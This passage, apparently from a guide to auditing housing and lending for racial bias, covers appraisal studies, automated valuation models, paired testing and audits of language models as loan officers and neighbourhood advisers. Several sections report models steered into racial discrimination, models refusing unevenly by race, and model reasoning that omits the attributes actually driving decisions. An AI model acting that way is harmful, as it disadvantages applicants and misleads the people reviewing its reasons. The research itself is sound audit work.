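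Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, looked for such faults in more than 2,000 appraisal reports. In *Appraising the Appraisal*, Williamson and Palim (2022) say that appraisers who overvalued homes tended to draw neighbourhood boundaries incorrectly and so misjudged price trends, while those who undervalued them tended to describe the property and its surroundings inaccurately. Both groups chose comparables that were too distant or too different.

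### Appraisals compared with contract prices

In a home purchase, the tester can compare the appraisal with the price the buyer has agreed to pay. Freddie Mac (2021), a government-sponsored mortgage company, did this for 12 million purchases between 2015 and 2020. Appraisals fell below the agreed price for 12.5 per cent of homes in Black census tracts and 7.4 per cent in white tracts. The figure for Latino tracts was 15.4 per cent, according to The Real Deal's *Freddie Mac study of 12 million appraisals shows racial disparity* (2021).

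Many appraisers who worked in both white and minority areas had a statistically significant gap of their own, so a few bad appraisers did not cause the pattern. Freddie Mac also checked whether appraisers used more distant comparables in minority tracts and whether minority buyers were overpaying. These and similar factors explained only a modest part of the gap.

The four-fifths rule would miss this disparity, as it would in tenant screening that most people pass. Low appraisals were 1.7 times as common in Black tracts, but the ratio of the rates at which appraisals reached the contract price was 0.94, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

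Contract price is a convenient benchmark because every sale has one, but it has two weaknesses. First, a low appraisal can stop a sale or cost the seller money, but it can also benefit the buyer by giving them a reason to ask for a lower price. Second, the contract price may be too low. If buyers offer $255,000 for a house that would sell for $300,000 in a white neighbourhood, and the appraiser also values it at $255,000, the test does not detect the undervaluation.

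The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, later published similar statistics from more than 47 million appraisals. In 2021, 13.4 per cent of appraisals in white tracts were below the contract price, compared with 19.2 per cent in minority tracts, according to My Compliance Resource's *Appraisal Bias Findings by the FHFA*.

Goldstein and Squires (2026), in *Fair housing advocacy*, argue that federal pressure on appraisers worked. They point to a sharp fall in both undervaluation and overvaluation in the early 2020s, when the Biden administration set up a task force on appraisal bias. The timing is weak evidence of cause because the housing market also changed abruptly in those years. Bidding wars push contract prices above recent comparables, which makes low appraisals more common everywhere. To credit the policy, a tester would need to show that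 the gap between Black and white areas narrowed by more than market conditions can explain.

### Appraisals compared with a model

A refinance has no contract price, so Fannie Mae used two of its own AVMs as the benchmark. Refinances are useful for testing appraisers' conduct because the appraiser usually meets the owner, and the loan file often records the owner's race. Williamson and Palim compared 1.8 million appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with the models' estimates. The table shows the median difference, and a positive figure means the appraiser's value was higher than the model's.

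| Owner and neighbourhood | Difference from first model | Difference from second model |
|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-white | −0.58% | −0.39% |
| Black owner, majority-Black | −0.25% | −0.63% |
| White owner, majority-white | +0.42% | +0.65% |
| White owner, majority-Black | +1.84% | +0.63% |

These differences are small. There was a larger difference in how often appraisals were at least 10 per cent above the first model's estimate. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, 23 per cent of white owners received appraisals that high, compared with 13 per cent of Black owners. Appraisals at least 10 per cent below the estimate showed no notable racial pattern.

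A sample of overvalued homes from 2021 suggests how this could happen. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, Fannie Mae's software identified badly located comparables as the main fault in 16.5 per cent of overvalued appraisals for white owners and 8.6 per cent for Black owners. Appraisers who overvalued white owners' homes were therefore more likely to have used comparables from outside the immediate area. Williamson and Palim caution that gentrification could also explain the difference in overvaluation. White owners may be concentrated on streets where prices are rising faster than the models can follow.

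The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, reached a similar conclusion about undervaluation. Peter (2022), one of its researchers, told a House committee that a study of more than 240,000 loans had found that racial bias by appraisers in refinancing was "uncommon and not systemic".

Fannie Mae built its AVMs, which it calls "neutral benchmarks", from a database of more than 54 million appraisals. If those appraisals were too low throughout Black neighbourhoods, the models' estimates probably would be too. Suppose the model values two similar houses in a Black neighbourhood at $255,000 each, and appraisers value the Black owner's house at $255,000 and the white owner's at $290,000. The study would classify the white owner's house as overvalued. But if both houses would be worth $300,000 without prejudice, the white owner's appraisal is more accurate and the Black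 owner's is $45,000 too low. Comparing appraisals with the model's estimates can show that appraisers treated two groups of owners differently, but not which group's appraisals were accurate.

### Swapped households

Some homeowners have tested appraisers by hiding their race. Money describes a Black woman and her white husband in Florida whose home was valued at $330,000. They took down family photographs, hid their Toni Morrison books and had the husband answer the door for the next appraisal, which was $465,000.

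Two such cases led to prominent lawsuits. Paul Austin and Tenisha Tate-Austin, a Black couple in Marin City, California, wanted to refinance their renovated home in early 2020. An appraiser valued it at $995,000. Weeks later, after a white friend posed as the owner, a second appraiser valued it at $1,482,500. The couple sued the first appraiser under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that she had relied too heavily on sales in Marin City, which has a large Black population in a mostly white county. They settled in 2023 for an undisclosed sum, and the appraiser agreed to attend training on the history of segregation in the area.

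Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, Black professors at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, applied to refinance in 2021. An appraiser valued their home at $472,000, and the lender, loanDepot, turned them down. After they removed their family photographs and had a white colleague stand in for them, another appraiser valued the home at $750,000. They sued the first appraiser and loanDepot. In 2024 loanDepot settled and agreed to change how it handles suspected appraisal bias. The settlement did not resolve the claim against the appraiser, who denied discriminating, or establish that race caused the lower valuation.

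The Justice Department has brought a similar case against the lender Rocket over the appraisal of a Black homeowner's property. Martinez (2026) reported in August that both sides were willing to settle, but no deal seemed imminent (*DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case*).

A single pair of appraisals can be strong evidence that something went wrong. If honest appraisals of the same house have a standard deviation of 7 per cent, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, and chance would rarely produce a gap above 30 per cent. The second appraisal was 49 per cent higher than the first in Marin City and 59 per cent higher in Baltimore. Smaller gaps need more caution, because owners usually seek a second appraisal when the first seems low. If the first was low by chance, the second will probably be higher even if the same person meets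 both appraisers.

Even a large gap between the two appraisals does not show that race was the cause, because a different appraiser produced each figure. A careless appraiser might have undervalued a white owner's house just as badly. To prove disparate treatment, the plaintiff needs evidence about the first appraiser's choices, such as better comparables that the appraiser passed over, or reports showing that the same appraiser searched more widely for comparables when valuing white owners' homes.

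One pair is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, since couples whose two appraisals match have no reason to sue or call a newspaper. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a fair lending group, ran a planned series of tests with interracial couples. Lilien (2022), in *Faulty Foundations*, reports that the white partners received higher values on average, with a difference of $46,000 in one case. Averaging over several homes reduces the role of chance, but a small series still gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

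### Why homes in Black neighbourhoods sell for less

Appraisers may be responsible for only a small part of the difference in home values. A 2018 Brookings Institution study by Andre Perry and two colleagues compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. The study used list prices from the property website Zillow and owners' estimates from the census, so its results concern the housing market as a whole, not appraisers.

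In *Know Your Price*, Perry (2019) explained the results to Congress. Homes in neighbourhoods where half the residents were Black had list prices 51 per cent lower than homes in neighbourhoods with no Black residents. Comparing prices per square foot reduced the gap to 35 per cent, because homes in Black neighbourhoods are smaller. The gap fell to 23 per cent with added controls for the housing stock and for neighbourhood features such as school test scores, commuting times, public transport and the number of petrol stations. Perry estimated the loss in majority-Black neighbourhoods at $48,000 per home, or $156 billion in total.

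In *The Increasing Effect of Neighborhood Racial Composition on Housing Values, 1980–2015*, Howell and Korver-Glenn (2020) used census data to study how the racial gap in home values had changed. They compared homes of similar age and size in neighbourhoods of similar socioeconomic status. The gap had doubled since 1980, according to Bloomberg's *A Neighborhood's Race Affects Home Values More Now Than in 1980* (2020). Homeowners reported the values, so this study does not measure appraisers' conduct either.

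AEI's researchers object that the gaps found in such studies reflect differences in income and credit, not race. They repeated the Brookings analysis with a control for residents' credit scores, and the gap fell to 0.3 per cent, according to American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data*. They also compared richer and poorer areas that were almost entirely white and found gaps at least as large as those between Black and other neighbourhoods. Peter makes the same objection to Howell and Korver-Glenn's study.

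Perry's team replied in Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* that adding neighbourhood income and education to their own model had reduced the gap only from 23 to 22 per cent. They said an earlier AEI analysis had found smaller gaps, of 16 and 9 per cent, mainly because it discarded neighbourhoods with incomes below 70 or above 110 per cent of the metropolitan median. This excluded poor Black neighbourhoods and rich white ones.

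The dispute therefore depends heavily on the credit score. Buyers' finances affect what they can pay, so leaving credit out could overstate the effect of race. But credit scores are also partly a result of home values, because a family with less home equity has less to fall back on after losing a job. Controlling for credit could therefore introduce included-variable bias. Few Black neighbourhoods have high average scores, so the regression also has to extrapolate to estimate home prices in such neighbourhoods.

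AEI's comparison of white areas shows that class differences can produce a large gap without race, but not that they produce the gap around Black neighbourhoods. A later Brookings report, *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes* (Rothwell and Perry, 2022), gives some reason to doubt that they do. It found a gap of 21 to 23 per cent for majority-Black neighbourhoods but none for majority-Latino ones. Hispanic consumers' credit scores fall between those of Black and white consumers, so if credit explained the whole gap, homes in Latino neighbourhoods should also sell for less.

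The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal for Latino tracts, which had the highest rate of low appraisals in Freddie Mac's data but no price gap in the Brookings model.

Rothwell and Perry concluded that appraisal bias explains only a fraction of the gap in Black neighbourhoods. The two think tanks thus agree that most of the gap has other causes, but disagree about whether buyers' prejudice or buyers' finances is responsible. Perry cites a survey in Houston that provides some direct evidence of prejudice. Researchers described imaginary neighbourhoods with different schools, crime rates, property values and racial compositions, then asked people whether they would buy a house there. Racial composition strongly affected white respondents' answers even when everything else was identical. Differences in credit or amenities cannot explain this result, although the survey did not measure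 actual offers on houses.

### How an accurate model passes the gap on

Suppose two identical houses stand in neighbourhoods with equally good schools, transport and flood protection. One sells for $300,000. The other sells for $255,000 because buyers avoid its neighbourhood on account of the Black residents. An AVM trained on sales like these predicts both prices exactly, so it passes every accuracy test while reproducing the 15 per cent gap in its valuations.

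The gap then affects what each owner can borrow. If each owes $200,000 and a lender will refinance up to 80 per cent of the home's value, the first owner can borrow $240,000 and have $40,000 left after repaying the old loan. The second can borrow $204,000 and have $4,000 left.

Hiding the neighbourhood from the model would make its valuations less accurate against sale prices. If no input distinguished the two places, the AVM could do no better than value both houses at the average, $277,500. The gap between the two valuations would disappear, but the first would be 7.5 per cent below the sale price and the second 8.8 per cent above it. The model would also lose any legitimate information that location carries.

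Pope and Sydnor's method would keep that information. The developer would train the AVM with the neighbourhood's racial composition as an input, then value every house as if it stood in a neighbourhood of average composition. This requires good data on everything else buyers care about. The correction could be close to zero if credit scores belong among the controls, as AEI argues, but could exceed 20 per cent if they do not.

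Any correction also exposes lenders and buyers to losses. Suppose a lender accepted a value of $300,000 for the second house and lent a buyer 95 per cent of it, or $285,000. If the buyer defaulted and the house sold for $255,000, the lender would lose $30,000 before costs. A buyer who paid $300,000 would lose $45,000 on resale if the prejudice persisted. A lender therefore has a serious argument that it needs to know the likely resale price, whatever the reason for it. The owner who wants to refinance can reply that using that price makes the lender's terms depend on other buyers' prejudice.

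Appraisers can add to the label bias. Williamson and Palim cite research finding that when a home appraised slightly below the contract price, the parties renegotiated more than half the time, and that the rate rose to 80 per cent for larger shortfalls. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $270,000, the appraiser values the home at $255,000, and the seller accepts the lower figure. The public record will show a sale at $255,000, which then becomes a comparable for the next appraiser and a training example for the next AVM. A developer with access to the original contract could train the model on $270,000 instead. That would remove the appraiser's contribution to the bias but not the effect of buyers who avoid the neighbourhood.

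### What each check can answer

**Error by neighbourhood** is the average size of the AVM's errors in each neighbourhood, whether its valuations are too high or too low. It shows whether the model is less reliable for some owners. Researchers at the Urban Institute reported in 2020 that AVM errors were larger, as a percentage of the sale price, in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. In 2024 they added data on each property's condition and used machine learning, and still found a difference. Lower home prices can explain part of such a difference, because an error of $15,000 is 5 per cent of a $300,000 sale price but 10 per cent of a $150,000 one. A tester should therefore report errors in dollars as well.

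The ratio of estimated value to sale price shows whether a model's estimates are too high or too low. If the median ratio is 1.00 in white neighbourhoods and 0.95 in Black ones, the model is undervaluing homes in Black neighbourhoods relative to what buyers pay.

Property-tax research uses the same ratio, but there a high valuation harms the owner. Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard studied 118 million American homes and found that Black and Hispanic owners faced a property-tax burden 10 to 13 per cent higher than that of white owners in the same jurisdiction, because local assessors had set their homes' official values too high relative to market prices. This happened partly because assessors paid too little attention to neighbourhood features that affect prices, and partly because minority owners appealed less often and won smaller reductions. They calculated that tying assessments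 to local price indices would remove 55 to 70 per cent of the inequality.

Their findings complicate any attempt to correct an AVM. If an assessor valued both houses in the example at $300,000, the owners would owe the same tax, although the second could sell for only $255,000. The second owner would pay about 18 per cent more tax relative to market value. A correction that helps an owner refinance would therefore raise the same owner's tax bill if an assessor used it, so a tester has to know what the valuation is for.

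**Repeat sales** compare the prices of the same house at two dates, so features that stay the same cancel out. This shows whether a gap is growing. Suppose the two houses sold for $200,000 and $170,000 ten years ago and have both gained 50 per cent since, reaching $300,000 and $255,000. The check finds no difference, although the second house was 15 per cent cheaper throughout. If they had sold for $240,000 and $228,000 ten years ago, the gains would be 25 and 12 per cent, and the check would show the gap widening. Renovations between sales can distort the result.

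**Matching on structure and amenities** compares similar houses in neighbourhoods with similar schools, transport and other features. Of the four checks, only this one detects the 15 per cent gap in the example. With real houses, the tester has to decide which differences count as legitimate. School quality affects what buyers will pay, but segregation helped to produce unequal schools, so controlling for school quality can hide part of the harm.

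| Check | Question it answers | Result for the two houses |
|---|---|---|
| Error by neighbourhood | Is the model less reliable in some places? | No error in either |
| Ratio to sale price | Does it value some places too high or too low relative to the market? | 1.00 in both |
| Repeat sales | Have prices grown at different rates? | None if the gap has stayed constant |
| Matching on structure and amenities | Do similar houses have different values? | $45,000, or 15 per cent |

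A matched gap in the AVM's values may reflect something buyers responded to that the data omit, so it does not prove label bias. A tester can run the same match on actual sale prices. If the gap is 15 per cent in both, the model is reproducing a gap already in the market. If it is 15 per cent in the model's values but 10 per cent in the prices, the model is adding 5 percentage points. A developer can correct that excess without settling what the house would be worth in a market without prejudice.

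### The federal rule on automated valuations

In August 2024 six federal agencies issued a rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) that took effect on 1 October 2025. It requires mortgage lenders, brokers and companies that package mortgages into securities to have policies and controls to ensure that the AVMs they use meet five standards. The rule applies when they use an AVM to decide on a loan on someone's main home, waive an appraisal or structure a mortgage-backed security. Congress had specified four of the standards: confidence in the estimates, protection against data manipulation, avoidance of conflicts of interest, and random testing. The agencies added the fifth, compliance with nondiscrimination laws.

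In the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), the agencies acknowledged that AVMs could repeat "historical patterns of discrimination" because of the data they use, but set no statistical test, threshold or benchmark for the fifth standard. A lender could check its AVM's errors by neighbourhood, find none and report that the model had passed, even if the model repeated the whole price gap. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) reports that the agencies declined to issue further guidance specific to the rule.

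Some commenters had argued that AVMs reduce bias because the software does not know the owner's race. That argument is fair for the swapped-household cases, where the problem was the appraiser's impression of the owner, but it does not address sale prices, which can reflect the race of the neighbours. Small banks and credit unions objected that they could not inspect vendors' models and made too few loans for a meaningful test. The agencies replied that lenders could work with vendors and outside testers but remained responsible for complying with the law. A vendor that tests its model across all its customers' loans would have far more data than any one small bank.

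The rule appears to remain in force in December 2026, and FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) still lists it as final. Its fifth standard requires compliance with "applicable" nondiscrimination laws, but the CFPB now denies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In February 2026 FHFA also repealed its separate fair lending regulation for the companies it oversees (*Fair Lending, Fair Housing, and Equitable Housing Finance Plans*, 2026). The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in appraisals and home loans, so lenders cannot safely limit their AVM tests to intentional discrimination. State attorneys general can also enforce the AVM rule against some lenders.

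Outside researchers have less evidence from recent years to work with. HUD disbanded the federal task force on appraisal bias in 2025, and FHFA has published no annual appraisal data for years after 2023, according to Goldstein and Squires. A housing law that took effect on 11 July 2026 requires the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, to study whether the government should collect appraisal data and share them with researchers and the public. The study is due by early March 2027.

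## Testing with matched pairs and simulated applicants

An outsider who cannot see a company's records can still approach it as a customer. In a paired test, two people of different races but with similar finances and housing needs contact the same landlord, and each separately records what the landlord tells them. The homeowners who hid their race from appraisers ran an informal version of this test. Paired tests mainly provide evidence of disparate treatment, because the landlord had the same reasons to accept both people.

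### *Havens* and the national studies

In 1978 a fair housing group in Richmond, Virginia, sent testers to ask about apartments owned by Havens Realty. Havens told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no vacancies, and told Kent Willis, who was white, that it did. Neither tester wanted an apartment. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue anyway, because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, according to the case summary on Justia. Willis could not sue as a tester because Havens had told him the truth.

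The Court also let the group sue over the resources it had spent countering the discrimination. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court called *Havens* an unusual case and refused to extend that reasoning to other organisations, but it left claims like Coleman's intact. An invented applicant has no such claim, so a simulated test of software can produce evidence, but someone else must bring the lawsuit.

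HUD has sponsored four national paired-testing studies of racial discrimination, the last in 2012. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes that last study, which included more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Both testers in a pair asked about the same recently advertised home and presented themselves as equally qualified. The table shows how many fewer homes agents mentioned and showed to minority testers than to white testers.

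| Testers | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black buyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |

Hispanic buyers heard about and saw roughly as many homes as white buyers. The civil rights policy group PRRAC points out that the testers were clearly qualified for the homes, so the study did not measure how agents treat people with weaker applications.

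The economist James Heckman raised a deeper objection in the 1990s. Researchers can match testers' paperwork but not everything an agent notices about them, and these unrecorded differences can create or hide a gap even if they average out to zero. Suppose a landlord accepts any applicant, white or Black, who earns at least 100 points for paperwork and manner combined. Manner scores average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 5 points among white testers and 10 among Black testers.

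| Paperwork worth | White testers accepted | Black testers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95 points | 16% | 31% |
| 105 points | 84% | 69% |

The landlord seems to favour Black testers when the paperwork is weak and white testers when it is strong. HUD's testers are well qualified, like those in the second row, so its results could in principle overstate or understate discrimination. Testing with both strong and weak paperwork helps researchers detect such errors.

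### Submitting the same file twice

Software largely avoids Heckman's problem, because a tester can submit the same file twice and change only one thing. The test has four steps:

1. Choose real or realistic files, including many near the cut-off, where a small change in the score can alter the decision.
2. Copy each file, change one attribute, and submit the two versions separately.
3. Resubmit some files unchanged. Language models can answer the same question differently, so a gap between versions matters only if it exceeds this noise.
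4. Count the pairs in which only one version succeeds.

McNemar's test uses only those pairs. If b is the number in which only the white version succeeds and c is the number in which only the Black version does, the gap in standard deviations is:

(b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

With 40 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second, the result is 30 ÷ √50, or 4.2.

Changing the name or race on a file shows whether the model uses that field directly, but it does not detect proxies, because the postcode, school and credit history stay the same. Suppose a model takes each applicant's credit score and subtracts 30 points if they live in zone B, where, as in the earlier example, 80 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants live. Any model without a name input, including this one, gives the same score to two files that differ only in name, so it passes the test whatever proxies it uses.

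A tester can also change the postcode, but has to decide which postcodes to compare. If flood risk again justifies 10 of the 30 points, the size of the gap depends on that choice.

| Comparison | Gap in score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Change the name only | 0 points | Direct use of the name |
| Move one applicant from zone A to zone B | 30 points | The full effect of the postcode, justified or not |
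| Assign postcodes in the proportions in which each group lives | 18 points | The average effect on the two groups |
| Compare real Black and white applicants who pose the same risk | 12 points | The part that risk does not explain |

Black applicants are 60 percentage points more likely to live in zone B, so the last two figures are 60 per cent of the full 30 points and 60 per cent of the 20 unjustified points. The final figure assumes that the difference in where applicants live is the same at every level of risk.

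A realistic test would change related fields together, such as postcode, school and employer, and take each combination from a real applicant, because invented combinations can be implausible. For example, software used in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) produced a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Changing more fields can reveal more proxies, but it also introduces more differences that a lender can justify.

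Comparing real applicants avoids invented files but requires a measure of their risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on the Philadelphia Fed's website, found that applicants' recorded finances explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Risk factors missing from the data accounted for at least some of that remainder. The researchers inferred those factors partly from the recommendations of government underwriting software, so their result is better evidence about lenders' discretion than about whether that software uses proxies.

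### Language models as loan officers

Changing a name is a more informative test of a language model, because the model processes everything in its prompt. In an early test, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made 6,000 files from 1,000 real mortgage applications by giving each application every combination of two races and three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

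The table shows how much worse Black applicants fared than otherwise identical white applicants in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the expanded version of the study.

| How the file conveyed race | Approval gap | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |
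| City with a large or small Black population | Not statistically significant | 0.06 percentage points |

The model may have used location even though the result for cities was weak. Bowen and colleagues compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black population shares in each state, but in twelve states those shares differed by less than five percentage points.

All eight models in the study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants when the prompt stated race. Claude 3 Opus also gave a usable answer for only 74 per cent of applicants described as Black, compared with nearly all those described as white. A tester who discards refusals would miss that difference.

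Later tests, most of which vary names, have produced mixed results. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) submitted 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3. It approved 27.27 per cent of applicants with typically white names and 27.13 per cent of those with typically Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a similar study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

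Changing the neighbourhood gave a very different result. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real mortgage applications from census tracts with large minority populations. In each, they replaced only the tract's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white tract of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the minority-tract version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic tracts in New York (54.7 per cent against 34.0 per cent).

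This is strong evidence that these models responded to a neighbourhood's racial makeup, but a lender's system might respond less strongly. The prompt stated the tract's minority percentage, so the models did not have to infer it from an address. The prompt also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. All four models were small, and real lenders had already refused every application in the sample.

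Results also differ on whether instructions help. In Bowen and colleagues' test, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, telling Llama 3.1 to ignore neighbourhood characteristics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but asking it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points. A lender therefore has to test the exact combination of model and prompt it plans to use.

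A model that passes these tests may still be easy to push into discriminating. Tripathy and Buckmann measured how Gemma's internal calculations differed between Black and white names, then added a magnified version of that difference while the model processed approved applications with white names. With enough magnification, the model refused almost all of them. It could therefore use race, although it did not appear to do so under the original prompt. Another prompt, which did not mention race, told the model to judge applicants' "social credibility" partly by their names. With that prompt, it approved 37.6 per cent of white-named applicants and 10.0 per cent of Black-named ones.

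### Whether a model's stated reasons reveal bias

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and a reviewer might check that reasoning for any use of race. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether such reasoning reveals the attributes that affect decisions, using seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. For each attribute, they wrote versions of the application with and without it, then examined the pairs in which the decision changed. They called an attribute an unverbalised bias if it shifted decisions significantly but appeared as a stated reason in no more than 30 per cent of those pairs.

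Adding a minority religious affiliation raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model's explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision changed. In the rest, they interpreted the same debts differently. In the loan test, all the unverbalised biases involving sex, race or religion favoured women or minority applicants, by 1.5 to 6 points. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include a rental application with fixed finances, also reports a different pattern from the 2024 mortgage study. A tester should therefore look for gaps in both directions, since the Fair Housing Act protects people of every race and sex.

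Three of the seven models also favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal writing style. Either preference could disadvantage immigrants even if the model favours minority names.

Other evidence suggests that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answers, with correlations usually below 0.6.

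The reasons a lender gives for a refusal can differ by race even when its decisions do not. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Mistral refused the original and white-tract versions of applications at nearly the same rate. Among applications from Hispanic tracts in New York that it refused in both versions, the refusals listed an average of 3.47 reasons for the originals and 2.56 for the white-tract versions. "Other" appeared as a reason for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the white-tract versions. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and an applicant cannot correct a problem described only as "Other". A test of these systems should therefore compare reasons as well as approval rates.

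### Neighbourhood recommendations and dialect

Steering means directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of a protected characteristic. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, So and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts to GPT-4 about renting and buying homes in ten large American cities. The model tended to recommend areas where the user's race was the majority. When users did not state their race, its recommendations most resembled those it gave white users.

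Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, tested seven models in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. They asked each model for five ZIP codes, varied the buyer's stated race and housing preferences, and checked whether the recommendations followed each area's racial composition. More models steered buyers when the prompts included preferences. Given the same family-oriented request in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent Black buyers mainly to majority-Black areas on the South Side and other buyers mainly to the North Side. In Houston, some models steered Black buyers away from majority-Black areas instead, so a test in one city does not show how a model behaves in another.

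Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, found almost no such effect in New York. Lo gave newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic a fixed list of 120 real listings for each of 150 invented renters and asked for recommendations. Of 48 planned comparisons involving identity, 47 showed no significant difference, and the other slightly favoured renters who disclosed a housing voucher.

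The difference in tasks is the most likely explanation. Samad and colleagues let the models choose from a whole city, while the models in Lo's study ranked listings they were given. The newer models may also steer less, and running both tasks on the same models would settle the question. Until then, a passing result on a fixed list should not reassure a company whose assistant suggests neighbourhoods from memory.

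Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) that a writer's dialect can also affect how a language model judges them. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted these speakers 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for speakers of standard American English. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more favourable answers.

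None of those decisions concerned housing, but *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) adapts the method to three housing scenarios. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when texts are judged together than when they are judged separately. A leasing assistant that ranks enquiries against one another therefore needs to be tested on enquiries judged together.

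The choice of signal may explain some of the disagreement among these audits. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement to signal race in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. Changing the type of signal altered the models' responses more than changing the race it signalled, and sometimes reversed which group fared better. A tester should therefore use several signals and report each result separately, because an average could hide a strong response to one of them.

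### Housing advertisements

Advertisers choose an eligible audience, but the platform's software selects who within it sees the advertisement. Outsiders cannot inspect how it does so. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements on Facebook to test whether the software skewed the audience.

"Discrimination through Optimization" compared who saw different Facebook advertisements that had the same target audience and budget. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the study used North Carolina voter records, which do. It targeted Black voters in some regions and white voters in others, then inferred viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people saw each advertisement. Reversing the regions showed whether location alone explained the result. Advertisements for homes for sale reached a whiter audience than those for rentals. The difference was also large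 for jobs, with advertisements for taxi work reaching an audience about 75 per cent Black and those for lumber work reaching one 72 per cent white.

The team also made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. The audience was still skewed by sex, and viewers' reactions to the image could not explain the skew.

The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it.

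The settlement measures the gap as a variance, the share of views that would have to go to another group for the viewers to match the eligible audience:

variance = ½ × (the sum of the absolute differences between each group's two shares)

By the end of 2023, the variance had to be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of covered advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0 per cent when measured by race. An advertisement can meet that limit even if Black users make up a much smaller share of the people it reaches than of the eligible audience.

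| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 70% |
| Black | 15% | 10% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% |
| Other | 5% | 4% |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is exactly 10 per cent and the advertisement passes. But Black users received two-thirds of the views expected from their share of the audience, while white users received about 17 per cent more than expected from theirs. The ratio of these rates is 0.57, below the four-fifths threshold. The variance measure gives little weight to a small group, even if its members see very few advertisements.

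Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, issued its first two reports on Meta's compliance in June and October 2023. In 2025 Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system with real advertisements and found that it reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. They also noted that the settlement counts views rather than individuals, so repeated views by a few Black users could improve the figures without the advertisement reaching anyone new. Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the settlement does not require Meta to keep the system after that.

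## Judging the justification and searching for a less discriminatory model

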